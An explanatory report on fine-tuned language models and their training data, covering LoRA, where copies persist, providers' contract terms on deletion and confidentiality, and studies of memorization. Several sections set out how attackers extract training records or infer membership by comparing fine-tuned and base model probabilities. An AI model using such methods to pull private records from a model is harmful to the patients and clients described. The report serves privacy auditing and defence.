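# Whether fine-tuning data can be controlled, withdrawn or kept from leaking

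## What happens to data when a model is fine-tuned on it?

Fine-tuning is further training of a language model on a smaller, chosen dataset to make it better at a particular kind of text or task. The starting model, called the base model, has already been pretrained on a vast amount of general text, most of it from the web. The widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives legal and medical text as typical reasons to fine-tune, since general training data may hold too little of either. Law firms and hospitals have plenty of such text, much of it confidential.

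Suppose a hospital wants a model that drafts discharge letters (the summaries doctors write when a patient goes home) in the hospital's own style. It uploads 50,000 of its letters to a company that offers fine-tuning as a service, and some hours later it has a customised model. Under the contract, the letters remain the hospital's, the company must delete them on request, and nobody else may read them. Whether the company can honour those terms depends on what happened to the letters during training.

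### One training step

Before a model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the model outputs the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. To generate text, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again.

Training uses the same prediction, except that the text already contains the right answer. Suppose one letter contains the sentence "Mrs Okafor is allergic to penicillin". The training program feeds in the text up to "to" and reads off the probability the model gives to "penicillin" (treated here as a single token). The loss, a measure of how wrong the prediction was, is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. At a probability of 0.02 the loss is 3.9, at 0.5 it is 0.7, and at 1 it is zero.

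The program then works out, for each of the model's weights, how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. (The weights are the numbers inside the model that determine its outputs, usually billions of them.) The full list of these slopes is the gradient. Each weight $w$ then takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

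where $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. In practice the program averages the loss over many tokens from a batch of letters before each step. One pass through all the letters is an epoch, and a job may run for several.

A single matrix of weights $W$ in the model turns an input vector $x$ into an output $y = Wx$. If $\bar{y}$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to that output, then the gradient for the weight in row $i$ and column $j$ is $\bar{y}_i x_j$. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from the American AI company Thinking Machines, gives this formula. It yields one product for every entry of the matrix, so training on the one word "penicillin" in the letter about Mrs Okafor's allergy changes practically all of the matrix's weights at once, and changes the model's other matrices too. The next letter changes the same weights, and the model keeps only the running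 total. Nothing marks which part of a weight's value came from which letter, so an engineer cannot delete Mrs Okafor's letter from the model as one would delete a row from a database.

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after each stage of training to measure how widely such changes spread. Supervised fine-tuning, the kind described here, left only 6–15% of the weights unchanged. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of giving it text to imitate, left 68.5–96% unchanged. These figures are for whole datasets and count any difference above a hundred-thousandth, so they don't measure how much one letter changed the weights. But when at least 85% of the weights have changed, it isn't obvious which ones to edit to remove a letter's influence.

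The letter may still be recoverable even though the model holds no labelled copy of it. Each training step on that sentence makes "penicillin" more probable after "Mrs Okafor is allergic to", and if the probability rises far enough, the model will complete the sentence for anyone who types its beginning. Fine-tuned models do reproduce some of their training text word for word, though the amount depends heavily on the data and on the test.

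### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so it produces a second model as large as the first, which is expensive to store. Each customised copy of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model with 175 billion weights, took up 350 gigabytes.

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method that has since become the usual one. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original matrix $W_0$ and trains two thin matrices beside it, $B$ and $A$, whose product goes on top:

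$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is a small number that the user chooses. $B$ starts at zero, so at first the addition changes nothing. For one 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 16 the arithmetic runs as follows:

- full fine-tuning trains 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers;
- LoRA trains 4,096 × 16 for $B$ and 16 × 4,096 for $A$, which makes 131,072 numbers, or one for every 128.

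The thin matrices together form an adapter, a small set of extra weights that works only with its base model. With rank 4 and adapters on only some of the matrices, Hu and colleagues cut the saved file for GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. This saves money for a company that serves many clients, because a single server can hold one base model and many clients' adapters in memory and apply the right one to each request. Thinking Machines found that LoRA matched the performance of full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, as long as the adapter covered all of the model's layers.

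The adapter appeals to the hospital because it keeps the effect of the letters in a separate file. Removing the adapter leaves the base model exactly as it was, but only if the two have been kept separate. To save computing time, a company can add $BA$ into $W_0$ once and keep the sum, which is called merging. Anyone who still has the adapter can subtract it again, but this is impossible for someone who has only the merged weights.

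Even a small adapter can have room for many patient records. Thinking Machines cite earlier research in which networks stored about 2 bits per weight, and estimate that ordinary text takes around 1 bit per token to memorize. By their article's parameter counts, a rank-16 adapter on every layer of an 8-billion-weight Llama model (one of Meta's models that anyone may download) has some 44 million weights. That is enough to store roughly 88 million tokens, while 50,000 letters of 500 tokens each come to 25 million. The 2-bit figure comes from artificial datasets and very long training, so this is an upper limit that a normal job would not approach. Even so, a contract should not count the adapter's size as a safeguard.

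### Where the data sits afterwards

When the job is done, the letters and their effects are in more places than the hospital may realise.

- The uploaded file is a plain, readable copy. OpenAI's *Your data*, the company's documentation on retention, gives the storage period for such files as "until deleted", unless the customer sets an expiry date.
- Logs and backups hold further copies. By default OpenAI keeps logs for detecting abuse for up to 30 days, and for longer if the law or a safety concern requires it. They may include prompts and replies, so new patient details can enter them whenever a doctor uses the finished model. Some customers can get approval for "zero data retention", but fine-tuning is not eligible for it. Routine backups, the hospital's own included, add copies on their own schedules.
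- Checkpoints are saved versions of the model from different moments in training. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide describes a full checkpoint after every epoch, of which the last three stay available. On Tinker, a fine-tuning service documented in Thinking Machines' *Manage Checkpoints*, a checkpoint stays until the user deletes it or a chosen expiry date passes. Tinker's checkpoints for resuming training also contain running averages of past gradients, which the training program calculated from the letters. The owner can publish a checkpoint to other users of the service.
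- The adapter sits on the company's servers and on any machine to which the hospital has downloaded it.
- Merged weights carry the adapter's effect inside what looks like an ordinary model.
- Synthetic data, meaning text that the fine-tuned model wrote, may go into test sets, research collections or the training of other models.
- Distilled models are smaller models that someone trained to imitate the fine-tuned one.

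Deleting the uploaded file does not delete anything else on this list. OpenAI, for instance, lists files and fine-tuning jobs separately, each with a retention period of "until deleted".

Synthetic data is the entry most likely to surprise readers, because organisations often produce it to avoid sharing real records. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, tested at Google whether it still leaks them. They planted 3,000 canaries (made-up records used only to detect leaks) in the emails of the bankrupt energy company Enron, repeating each one ten times, and fine-tuned a 12-billion-weight model on the result. That model then wrote 100,000 new emails, and the researchers trained a second model on those emails alone. The second model gave systematically higher probabilities to the canaries than to 3,000 similar unused records,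 and it could supply the endings of a significant number of them. It leaked much less than the first model did. The canaries were also deliberately odd and repeated, so a discharge letter that occurs once would presumably leak less.

Searching the synthetic text for patients' names would not settle whether it leaks their data either. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) searched synthetic text for fragments of planted records. A typical run of four tokens from a record did not occur there at all, whether or not the record had been in the training data. A slight shift in which words tended to appear together revealed that a record had been used.

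Distillation passes on less of the training data, but still some. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) found 1,955 training passages that a large "teacher" model could reproduce but an ordinarily fine-tuned small model could not. A small "student" trained to match the teacher's probabilities reproduced 18 of them. Students trained instead on the teacher's written output, as OpenAI's guide suggests for building a cheaper model, picked up 2.7 times as many of the passages specific to the teacher. The figures do not apply directly to hospital letters, because the experiment used public web pages and the student trained on the same pages as the teacher. Deleting the teacher does not affect a student that already exists.

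### Who is involved, and what they can reach

The hospital is a contributor, meaning a person or organisation whose data goes into fine-tuning. It is also the client, because it pays for the job. The company that runs the training or hosts the result is the provider. A contributor isn't always the client. If ten hospitals pool their letters and one of them signs the contract, the other nine are contributors with no direct control over the provider. The patients described in the letters are even further removed from the provider, and have usually signed nothing with it. End users, such as the hospital's doctors, type into the finished model. An attacker is anyone who tries to extract training data from the model, and could be an outsider, a curious end user or an employee of the provider.

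How much an attacker can do depends on the level of access.

An attacker who can see only the model's text outputs sends prompts and reads replies, as in a chat window. They can type the start of a letter and see whether the model finishes it.

Token probabilities reveal more, because they show how expected a given text is even when the model would never write it out. Mitchell and colleagues score a candidate record $c$ by how much fine-tuning raised its probability:

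$$s(c) = \log P_{\text{fine-tuned}}(c) - \log P_{\text{base}}(c)$$

If a letter scores much higher than comparable letters, it was probably in the training data. Inferring this is called membership inference. It can do harm without revealing any text, since being in a cancer clinic's dataset suggests that a patient has had cancer.

Someone with the weights can do all of this on a private machine, with no provider to limit or log the queries, and can also train the model further. If the base model is open-weight, subtracting its weights from those of a merged model recovers the product $BA$, which is the exact change fine-tuning made. The provider normally has this level of access from the start, and everyone else gets it once a client publishes the model.

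### The three promises

The assurances that providers give about fine-tuning data come down to three.

The first is control, which means that the hospital's letters remain its own, the provider uses them only for the hospital's purposes, and the hospital can take the resulting adapter or whole model elsewhere. Moving a model has become urgent for some clients because OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning. It will accept no new jobs from its remaining customers after January 6, 2027. Models that clients fine-tuned from GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 will stop working on January 14, together with those base models.

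The second promise is that the provider will remove the data if the hospital ends the contract or Mrs Okafor objects to the use of her letter. Deleting the uploaded file is simple. Removing the data from the weights could mean anything from deleting an adapter to retraining a model without one letter out of 50,000, and contracts do not always make clear which.

The third promise is that the data will not leak, meaning that no other client, end user or outsider will learn from the model what the letters contain. How believable this is depends on how much access people have to the model. The promise may hold if they can only use a chat window, but fail if they can download the weights.

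## What do providers promise about fine-tuning data?

A hospital will find its provider's promises about fine-tuning data spread across a services agreement, product terms, a data processing agreement and a privacy page. A slogan such as OpenAI's "Your data is your data" combines five separate promises: not to train the provider's own models on the data, to reserve the custom model for the client, to delete files, to keep them confidential, and to leave ownership with the client. A provider can keep any one of these promises without having made the others.

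### Training the provider's own models

Under the May 2025 version of its Services Agreement, OpenAI may use customer content only to provide the service, comply with the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse. It needs the customer's explicit agreement before using the content to improve its services. Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* (2026), which cover the company's fine-tuning service, contain a similar pledge and also bar the company from sharing content with anyone else for that purpose.

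These clauses should keep the letters out of models that other customers use. They don't restrict what the hospital's own model learns, because training that model is the service.

The Thinking Machines pledge may also have a gap. The attached data processing agreement lets the company anonymise personal data and process the result "for its own purposes", and this agreement overrides the main terms on data processing. The hospital could argue that the ban on using its letters to improve the company's technology still applies once they are anonymised, but the wording doesn't settle this.

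Removing names protects patients far better than it protects a firm's know-how. In the legal commentary *Customer data for AI use*, Brown (2026) imagines a manufacturer that gives an AI vendor twenty years of equipment-failure records, quality reports and troubleshooting guides. The vendor removes employee names, customer identifiers and serial numbers before using the records to improve its system. The anonymised records still show which combination of vibration, temperature and maintenance history predicts a failure three weeks ahead, which is far more useful to a competitor than the details of any single failure. If the vendor then sells the improved system to other manufacturers, they benefit from the first firm's experience without seeing any of its documents. Brown calls this a "knowledge leak" and points out that deleting the records afterwards does not necessarily delete what the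 system learned.

The example is hypothetical, and it is unclear how much one firm's records would improve a shared model. But it shows why a client with valuable methods needs a limit on what the provider may train with its records, as well as a promise to remove names.

### Exclusive use of the custom model

OpenAI (2026) promises on its enterprise privacy page that custom models are "yours alone to use". ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, quotes a fuller version from the same document, in which OpenAI promises never to serve a fine-tuned model to other customers or use it to train other models. The promise not to train other models rules out distilling the hospital's model into another one.

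Exclusivity restrains only the provider, not a doctor, or someone using a doctor's login, who tries to extract letters from the model. It may also not be fully binding. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), the rules for individual products, mention fine-tuning files only in the exceptions to OpenAI's promise to cover certain copyright and similar claims against customers. OpenAI has changed the privacy page before, so a client that depends on exclusivity would do better to get it into the signed agreement.

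Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell fine-tuning through their cloud services. In their documentation as of 2025, all three promised not to train their general models on customers' data without permission, and to reserve each tuned model for the customer that made it.

### Deletion

During a contract with OpenAI, deleting the fine-tuning files and jobs is up to the hospital. OpenAI promises to delete all customer content within thirty days of the contract ending, with exceptions for legal duties and abuse.

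Thinking Machines Lab promises less by default. It tries to keep the client's content available for download for thirty days after most terminations. After that it may delete the content at its "sole discretion", but does not have to. If the client asks in writing, the company must delete or return personal data, unless the law requires it to keep them, and must return or destroy confidential material and certify any destruction. Copies in routine backups are exempt from the rule on confidential material.

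Thinking Machines defines customer content as prompts, outputs and uploaded datasets, and defines fine-tuned models separately. A promise about "customer content" therefore doesn't clearly cover the adapter or the checkpoints.

Thinking Machines' acceptable use policy forbids health information, so under the standard terms the hospital shouldn't upload discharge letters. If Thinking Machines ended the contract over that breach, the hospital would also lose the thirty-day download period. A separately negotiated enterprise agreement could change these terms. OpenAI requires customers to sign a healthcare addendum before they process protected health information, and warns that some of its services are not designed for such data.

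### Confidentiality, and whether weights "reflect" the letters

A confidentiality clause limits who may see the letters and what they may do with them, but some people may still read them. Thinking Machines Lab reserves the right to review customers' content by hand to check that they follow the rules. Its approved subcontractors include Google for cloud computing and OpenAI for content moderation. Its duty of confidentiality lasts until five years after the contract ends, or indefinitely for trade secrets. The OpenAI agreement does not list confidentiality among the clauses that survive termination, although rights the client has already acquired continue.

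The Thinking Machines clause on returning information requires the company, on written request, to return or destroy "all materials containing or reflecting" the client's confidential information. If trained weights count as such materials, the client can have the model destroyed as well as the files.

"Containing" is hard to apply to weights, since no part of the adapter file is a readable copy of a letter. A model that completes the sentence about Mrs Okafor's allergy arguably contains that sentence, but someone would have to show that it does. "Reflecting" fits better, because the letters shaped the adapter's values, and someone with the adapter can test whether a particular letter was probably used in training.

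There are arguments against applying this clause to fine-tuned models. Lawyers wrote clauses like it for notes and summaries that a recipient makes from confidential documents, and the terms treat fine-tuned models as a separate category. Any conflicting provision elsewhere in the agreement also overrides the clause.

The wider reading still seems more natural, and it would be easy to follow for a single client. The provider would delete the adapter, its checkpoints and any merged copies, and keep the base model, which wasn't trained on the letters. The wider reading works badly when ten hospitals have pooled their letters and one leaves. The shared adapter reflects letters from all ten, so following the clause literally would destroy a model that the other nine still want. An authoritative answer may take a long time, because disputes under these terms go to confidential arbitration. Statutory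 rights to erasure don't depend on this wording.

### Ownership

Thinking Machines Lab keeps ownership of its base models but "does not claim ownership in any incremental changes" that the client makes by fine-tuning them. With LoRA, those changes are easy to identify because they are the adapter. However, the company does not expressly transfer any rights in them to the client. OpenAI, by contrast, assigns to the customer whatever rights it has in the text its models generate. Owning an adapter is of little use without lawful access to the base model it was trained on. If that model came from a third party, the third party's licence governs its use.

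OpenAI's terms are less clear about who owns a fine-tuned model. The ownership clause covers inputs and outputs, and the customer gains no intellectual property in the services. A fine-tuned copy of GPT-4.1 is not obviously an input, an output or part of the services. Maginative's *OpenAI Clarifies its Data Privacy Practices for API Users*, an undated trade report that may be old, describes OpenAI as owning the fine-tuned models while giving the customer exclusive access. Under that arrangement, nobody else can use the hospital's model, but the hospital has no right to a copy and loses the model when OpenAI retires the base model.

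### The 2026 dispute over stored prompts

In June 2026 an argument broke out over a different kind of data, the prompts that businesses send to finished models and the replies they get back. Some businesses had zero-data-retention agreements, under which the provider stores neither the prompts nor the replies after answering. On June 9 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began requiring 30-day storage for its strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned clients that the rule overrode their existing zero-retention agreements. *As OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) quotes an adviser who saw an "almost allergic reaction" among companies.

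Anthropic wanted the data to catch misuse that no single request reveals. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets through. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in limited cases, such as when automated systems flag possible harm, and a tamper-proof log records each access.

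In July, Satya Nadella, chief executive of Microsoft, and Alex Karp, chief executive of the data-analysis company Palantir, warned businesses that they risked losing their intellectual property to the leading AI laboratories. Nadella argued that customers must reveal proprietary knowledge to make a model useful, on top of the money they pay for it. Both companies sell businesses other ways of using AI on their own data, so neither is a neutral critic. The Next Web's *Nadella says you pay for AI twice* added that Microsoft had helped to build the system Nadella was complaining about.

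OpenAI and Anthropic replied that they do not train on enterprise data by default. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* stated that the company had never done so without explicit permission "and never will". These statements address training, but some of the worry was about subtler kinds of learning. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* reported that both companies collect metadata on how corporate customers use their products. OpenAI said it did this to understand that use, and Anthropic described its data as aggregated and anonymised. Neither company has made clear exactly what it collects.

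In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, published on August 19, 2026, OpenAI promised to keep offering zero data retention to eligible customers and previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. Either the customer stores its own prompts and replies, or OpenAI stores them encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. Automated software looks for patterns of misuse across them and sends OpenAI only the type and severity of any problem. OpenAI's staff never see the text unless the customer chooses to share it.

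Anthropic announced a similar scheme, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on September 1. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, reports that it entered public beta in November. Alerts go to the customer's own security team and contain no prompts or replies. The 30-day rule remains the default for everyone else and now also covers Fable 5.2 (Anthropic, *Covered Models*), although some eligible customers temporarily have zero retention.

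None of these offers removes the stored copy of a fine-tuning dataset, which OpenAI excludes from zero retention. Anthropic's retention setting applies to requests and responses, and its *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* says the setting excludes features that have to store data, such as file uploads. A hospital's zero-retention agreement may protect what its doctors type well without protecting the letters it uploaded for training. Retention and training are also independent, so a company can store data for 30 days and never train on it, or train on data and delete the file the same evening.

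### Exceptions to deletion

Providers keep some data for safety reasons regardless of the customer's settings. OpenAI retains images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, even under zero retention. To investigate or prevent severe risks, it may also withdraw a customer's zero retention for particular models, after written notice, and let staff review flagged content. Anthropic keeps flagged conversations for longer than 30 days.

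Legal duties are harder for a client to foresee, because they can arise from a lawsuit the client isn't part of. In May 2025 Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted the logs as evidence. The order covered conversations that ChatGPT users had deleted and the outputs of business customers who connected their own software to OpenAI's models. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise users or customers with zero retention, whose logs OpenAI did not store. The duty to save new logs ended that September, but OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved.

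The order covered outputs, so it did not require fine-tuning files to be kept. It could still apply to a fine-tuned model's replies, including any patient details in them. Another court could order a provider to preserve training files or checkpoints if they were evidence. Neither OpenAI nor Thinking Machines would breach its contract by obeying, because both companies' deletion clauses exempt data that the law requires them to keep.

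### What a client can recover after a breach

If a provider breaks a promise, the client can seek damages, which are money for the client's losses, or an injunction, which is a court order to do or stop doing something. Both companies' standard terms limit damages.

OpenAI caps its total liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. After a breach of confidentiality, the customer can also claim indirect losses such as lost profits, but the cap still applies unless there was gross negligence, wilful misconduct or one of a few other exceptions. A hospital that had paid $5,000 in that period could recover at most $5,000 for a leak caused by ordinary carelessness, even if contacting the affected patients cost far more.

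Thinking Machines Lab sets its cap at the same twelve months of fees or $100, whichever is greater. The cap does not apply to violations of the law, so the client could recover more if a leak also broke a privacy statute. Under both contracts, the customer must cover the provider's costs if a third party sues over the customer's content. Mrs Okafor would probably have to rely on privacy law, because the Thinking Machines terms give people outside the contract no rights under it.

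The hospital must also find out that a breach has happened. Thinking Machines allows one audit a year, with thirty days' notice and a mutually agreed scope. OpenAI supplies an independent auditor's report on its security at most once a year. These checks can reveal poor access controls but are unlikely to show whether somebody trained a model on one client's letters.

An injunction could force the provider to stop using an adapter and delete its copies, if the hospital can show that they exist. In both contracts, the parties accept that money alone may not make up for disclosing confidential information. But a court cannot undo the disclosure once a competitor has learned a way of predicting machine failures or other people have read a patient's diagnosis.

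## How much of its fine-tuning data does a model memorize?

How much the hospital should worry about a leak depends partly on how much of its letters the model can reproduce. Published memorization rates range from about one passage in 6,700 to more than nine in ten phone numbers. The rates vary partly because the data and training differ, and partly because researchers define memorization differently.

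### Four ways to count

The usual test measures discoverable memorization. The tester gives the model 50 tokens from a training record and lets it write the next 50. The record counts as memorized only if all 50 match the record. The test uses greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, so a given prompt produces the same answer every time.

Exact matching is a strict test. If the model's version of Mrs Okafor's letter has one comma out of place, the letter doesn't count as memorized, even if the diagnosis and the allergy are both right. Near-verbatim tests allow small differences. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) accepted any continuation that scored at least 0.75 on BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences that runs from 0 to 1. On computer code with duplicates removed, 7.2% of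 passages passed, about three times as many as matched exactly.

Repeated attempts can raise the count further if the software picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, because each attempt can give a different result. Suppose the model produces the right continuation of a record in 5% of attempts. Over 32 attempts, the chance that at least one is right is $1 - 0.95^{32}$, or about 81%. Greedy decoding would miss this record if a wrong token were slightly more probable at even one point.

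Tests of a single fact, such as a phone number, often give much higher rates because the model has fewer tokens to get right. If each token had an independent 95% chance of being correct, the model would get 50 in a row 8% of the time and 10 in a row 60% of the time. The tester can also supply all the text that leads up to the fact.

*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (Wang and Asokan, 2026) shows that how much fine-tuning data a model reproduces can depend heavily on the prompt. The researchers fine-tuned LLaDA-8B, a model that can fill gaps anywhere in a text, on 10,000 Enron emails. Given the first 50 tokens of a passage, the model reproduced 1.95% of the email addresses in the rest. Given all the text around an address, it reproduced 40.5%. The base model reproduced only 1.4% in the second test, so fine-tuning accounts for nearly all of the 40.5%.

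A model can sometimes guess the right words without having seen the record, so the 40.5% would be hard to interpret without the comparison to the base model. To account for such guesses, Borkar and colleagues exclude every passage that the base model already reproduces. *TRAP* (2026) scores only the sensitive words in a document. It splits the data in half, trains a model on each half and uses each model as the reference for the other.

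### Six kinds of text

Borkar and colleagues ran the strict 50-token test on six large collections of text. They took a million 128-token passages from each and fine-tuned small models from three families on them, in a single pass through the data. The table gives the percentage of passages each model memorized.

| Text | Pythia 1.4B | Qwen-2.5 1.5B | Llama-3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 0.015 | 0.034 | 0.048 |
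| Books | 0.053 | 0.061 | 0.16 |
| Mathematics | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Computer code | 2.56 | 3.97 | 3.23 |
| Chatbot conversations | 4.09 | 4.60 | 6.12 |
| Enron emails | 4.59 | 2.94 | 4.11 |

For Pythia, that is about 46,000 passages of email but only 150 of web text. Many of the 46,000 are probably harmless. Enron's emails are full of headers, disclaimers and forwarded text, and the memorized web passages that the paper prints include cookie notices and Bible verses. The rate doesn't measure how many passages contain anything confidential.

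The hospital's 50,000 letters, at 500 tokens each, would make about 195,000 passages of this length. The model would memorize around 30 of them at Pythia's rate for web pages, and around 9,000 at its rate for emails. Discharge letters were not among the six collections, but they share a lot of standard wording, so the email figure is probably the better guide.

Larger models memorize more. The researchers fine-tuned five sizes of Qwen-2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion weights, on code, conversations and web pages. The memorization rate $m$ grew with the number of weights $N$ as a power law:

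$$m \propto N^{b}$$

The exponent $b$ was 0.39 for conversations, 0.43 for code and 0.83 for web pages. A model ten times larger would therefore memorize $10^{0.39} \approx 2.5$ times as many conversations and $10^{0.83} \approx 6.8$ times as many web passages. The team fitted each curve to only five model sizes, so these estimates are imprecise. For conversations, the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 4.3 times as many. The team did not fit a curve for email.

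### Predicting which records are at risk

Borkar and colleagues could also predict which passages a model would memorize before fine-tuning it. For each passage, they measured how well it compresses, how probable it is under the base model, and how much one training step on it lowers the loss. On average, memorized passages were more repetitive, more probable and quicker to learn than the rest. They trained a classifier on these measurements, using the results of one earlier fine-tuning run, and used it to rank new passages by their risk of being memorized.

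For Pythia, the riskiest 1% contained 94.6% of the web passages and 97.9% of the book passages that the model went on to memorize. It contained only 7.2% of the memorized conversations, though that is still above the 1% expected by chance. A classifier trained on one kind of text also worked well on most other kinds, so a hospital might be able to use one that someone else had trained.

The researchers then removed the riskiest 10% of passages and fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 1.5B again. Memorization of web pages and books fell to zero. For code it fell from 3.72% to 1.87%, and for conversations from 4.87% to 2.90%. Removing a random 10% instead changed each rate by only a few per cent of its value, so the improvement did not come from training on less data. Removing the riskiest passages raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts new text, by at most 1.6%.

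A client that controls its own dataset could do this with little effort before uploading anything. It reduces the number of memorized records but does not protect any particular patient, and the rates for code and conversations show that many memorized records can remain. The removal experiment did not include email.

### Repetition and templates

Repetition is the best-known cause of memorization. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine, 2025) tested its effect with phone numbers in Enron emails. The researchers mixed 2,000 emails that contained phone numbers into 14,500 others. Half of the 2,000 appeared once, and the rest appeared two, three, four or five times. After fine-tuning two small models with LoRA, they gave each model the text that came before each number and checked whether it produced the exact digits.

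Llama-3.2-1B completed 33.5% of the numbers from emails that appeared once and 73.6% of those from emails that appeared five times. Qwen-2.5-1.5B completed 44.8% and 94.4%, respectively. Most of the rise came by the third copy, when Qwen completed 87.6%.

The effect of repetition is clear, but the figures for emails that appear only once are probably too high. Training made three passes over the data, so it used even those emails three times. The researchers counted copies of an email, but a phone number in someone's signature can occur in many different emails. They also did not report how many numbers the base models could complete. Furukawa and Oprea (2026) point out in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* that public collections such as Enron may already have been in the pretraining data, in which case fine-tuning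 may only make already memorized data easier to retrieve. Wang and Asokan's base models recovered almost no Enron phone numbers, which suggests that pretraining is not the main explanation, but those were different models.

A model can also memorize a passage because parts of it recur elsewhere, even if the whole passage occurs only once. Borkar and colleagues compared memorized passages with others that were equally easy to learn, and counted how often their eight-token fragments appeared in the rest of the fine-tuning data. In one group of mathematical passages, the median count was about 4,700 for memorized passages and 35 for the others. A model fine-tuned on discharge letters is therefore likely to memorize stock paragraphs about wound care or follow-up appointments first.

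Extra passes through the data work much like extra copies, since the model trains on the same text again. Borkar and colleagues used one pass, while Wang and Asokan used five to make sure there was memorization to measure. A client that trains for several passes should therefore expect higher rates than those in the table.

### Whether the model can copy the answer

Repetition has much less effect if the model doesn't need to memorize the text. Chat models are typically fine-tuned on pairs of an input and a desired reply, with the loss computed only on the reply. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) studied what happens when a secret in the reply also appears in the input.

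They added canaries to a set of bank customers' questions. Each canary had an invented customer name and a four-digit reference code, and the reply always contained the code. In one version of the data the input contained it too, and in the other it was blacked out. After fine-tuning OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B, the researchers hid the code and ranked all 10,000 possible codes by the probability that the model gave them. They report the result as exposure:

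$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 10{,}000 - \log_2(\text{rank of the true code})$$

If the true code ranks first, exposure reaches its maximum of 13.29. A model that guesses at random would typically rank it around 5,000th, which gives an exposure of 1.

Median exposure reached the maximum after 16 appearances when the input had hidden the code during training, but was still below 1.2 after 64 appearances when the input had shown it. An exposure below 1.2 corresponds to a rank of about 4,350th or worse. The model trained with the code visible had learned to copy it from the input, and when the researchers put a different code there, the model reproduced the new one every time.

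The design of the training pairs therefore matters for the hospital. If the doctor's notes in the input mention Mrs Okafor's penicillin allergy, the model can learn to copy it from the notes into the letter. If the notes leave it out, the model can lower its loss on the word "penicillin" only by linking the allergy to her name or other details of her case.

Memorization also depends on when in training the model sees a canary. In a smaller model that saw each canary eight times and was trained with steps of constant size, moving those appearances from the first fifth of training to the last fifth improved the true code's median rank from about 1,040th to 90th. But when Schwarzschild and colleagues trained on the bank questions and shrank the steps towards the end, as many training programs do, the model memorized late canaries less strongly than early ones.

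How much a model memorizes of one record can also depend on the other records in the dataset. Among the bank questions, canaries that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.36 when all the canaries appeared four times. The median for those same canaries rose to the maximum when the dataset also included canaries that appeared more often. If ten hospitals pool their letters, how much the model memorizes of one hospital's letters may therefore depend on what the other nine contribute. The canaries all had the same artificial format, so the effect may be weaker for real letters.

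### Full fine-tuning against LoRA

Some evidence suggests that LoRA greatly reduces memorization. In *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, Wang and Li (2025) fine-tuned versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on scientific papers. They had each model write 1,000 texts from an almost empty prompt and ran plagiarism-detection software on the results. With full fine-tuning and 20 copies of each paper, the software flagged paraphrased copying in more than half of the texts. With LoRA, it flagged almost nothing, regardless of the number of copies.

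But Al Sahili and colleagues also used LoRA, and their models completed up to 94.4% of the phone numbers. The most likely reason for the difference is that Wang and Li's prompts contained no part of any record, while Al Sahili and colleagues' prompts contained the text leading up to each number. A model that rarely produces a record on its own may still complete it for someone who has the beginning.

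Direct comparisons of LoRA and full fine-tuning give mixed results. In Wang and Asokan's tests with 50-token prompts, LLaDA reproduced fewer email addresses after LoRA than after full fine-tuning (0.51% against 1.95%), but slightly more verbatim passages from a general text collection (0.29% against 0.18%). *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) reports substantial memorization after 20 passes with LoRA, although joining several training examples into one long sequence greatly reduced it. LoRA may reduce memorization, but the hospital can't assume that it will.

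### Names in real hospital records

The closest experiment to the hospital's situation comes from Munich. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues fine-tuned models on 26,306 German discharge summaries from a university hospital's orthopaedics department, training them to write the follow-up plan from the rest of the summary. Personal names appeared only in the inputs, so training never required a model to produce one.

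The researchers then gave Llama-3.2-1B the 50 tokens before a name and counted correct completions, with and without fine-tuning.

| Test | Base model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1 | 1 |
| 32 attempts per prompt | 82 | 71 |
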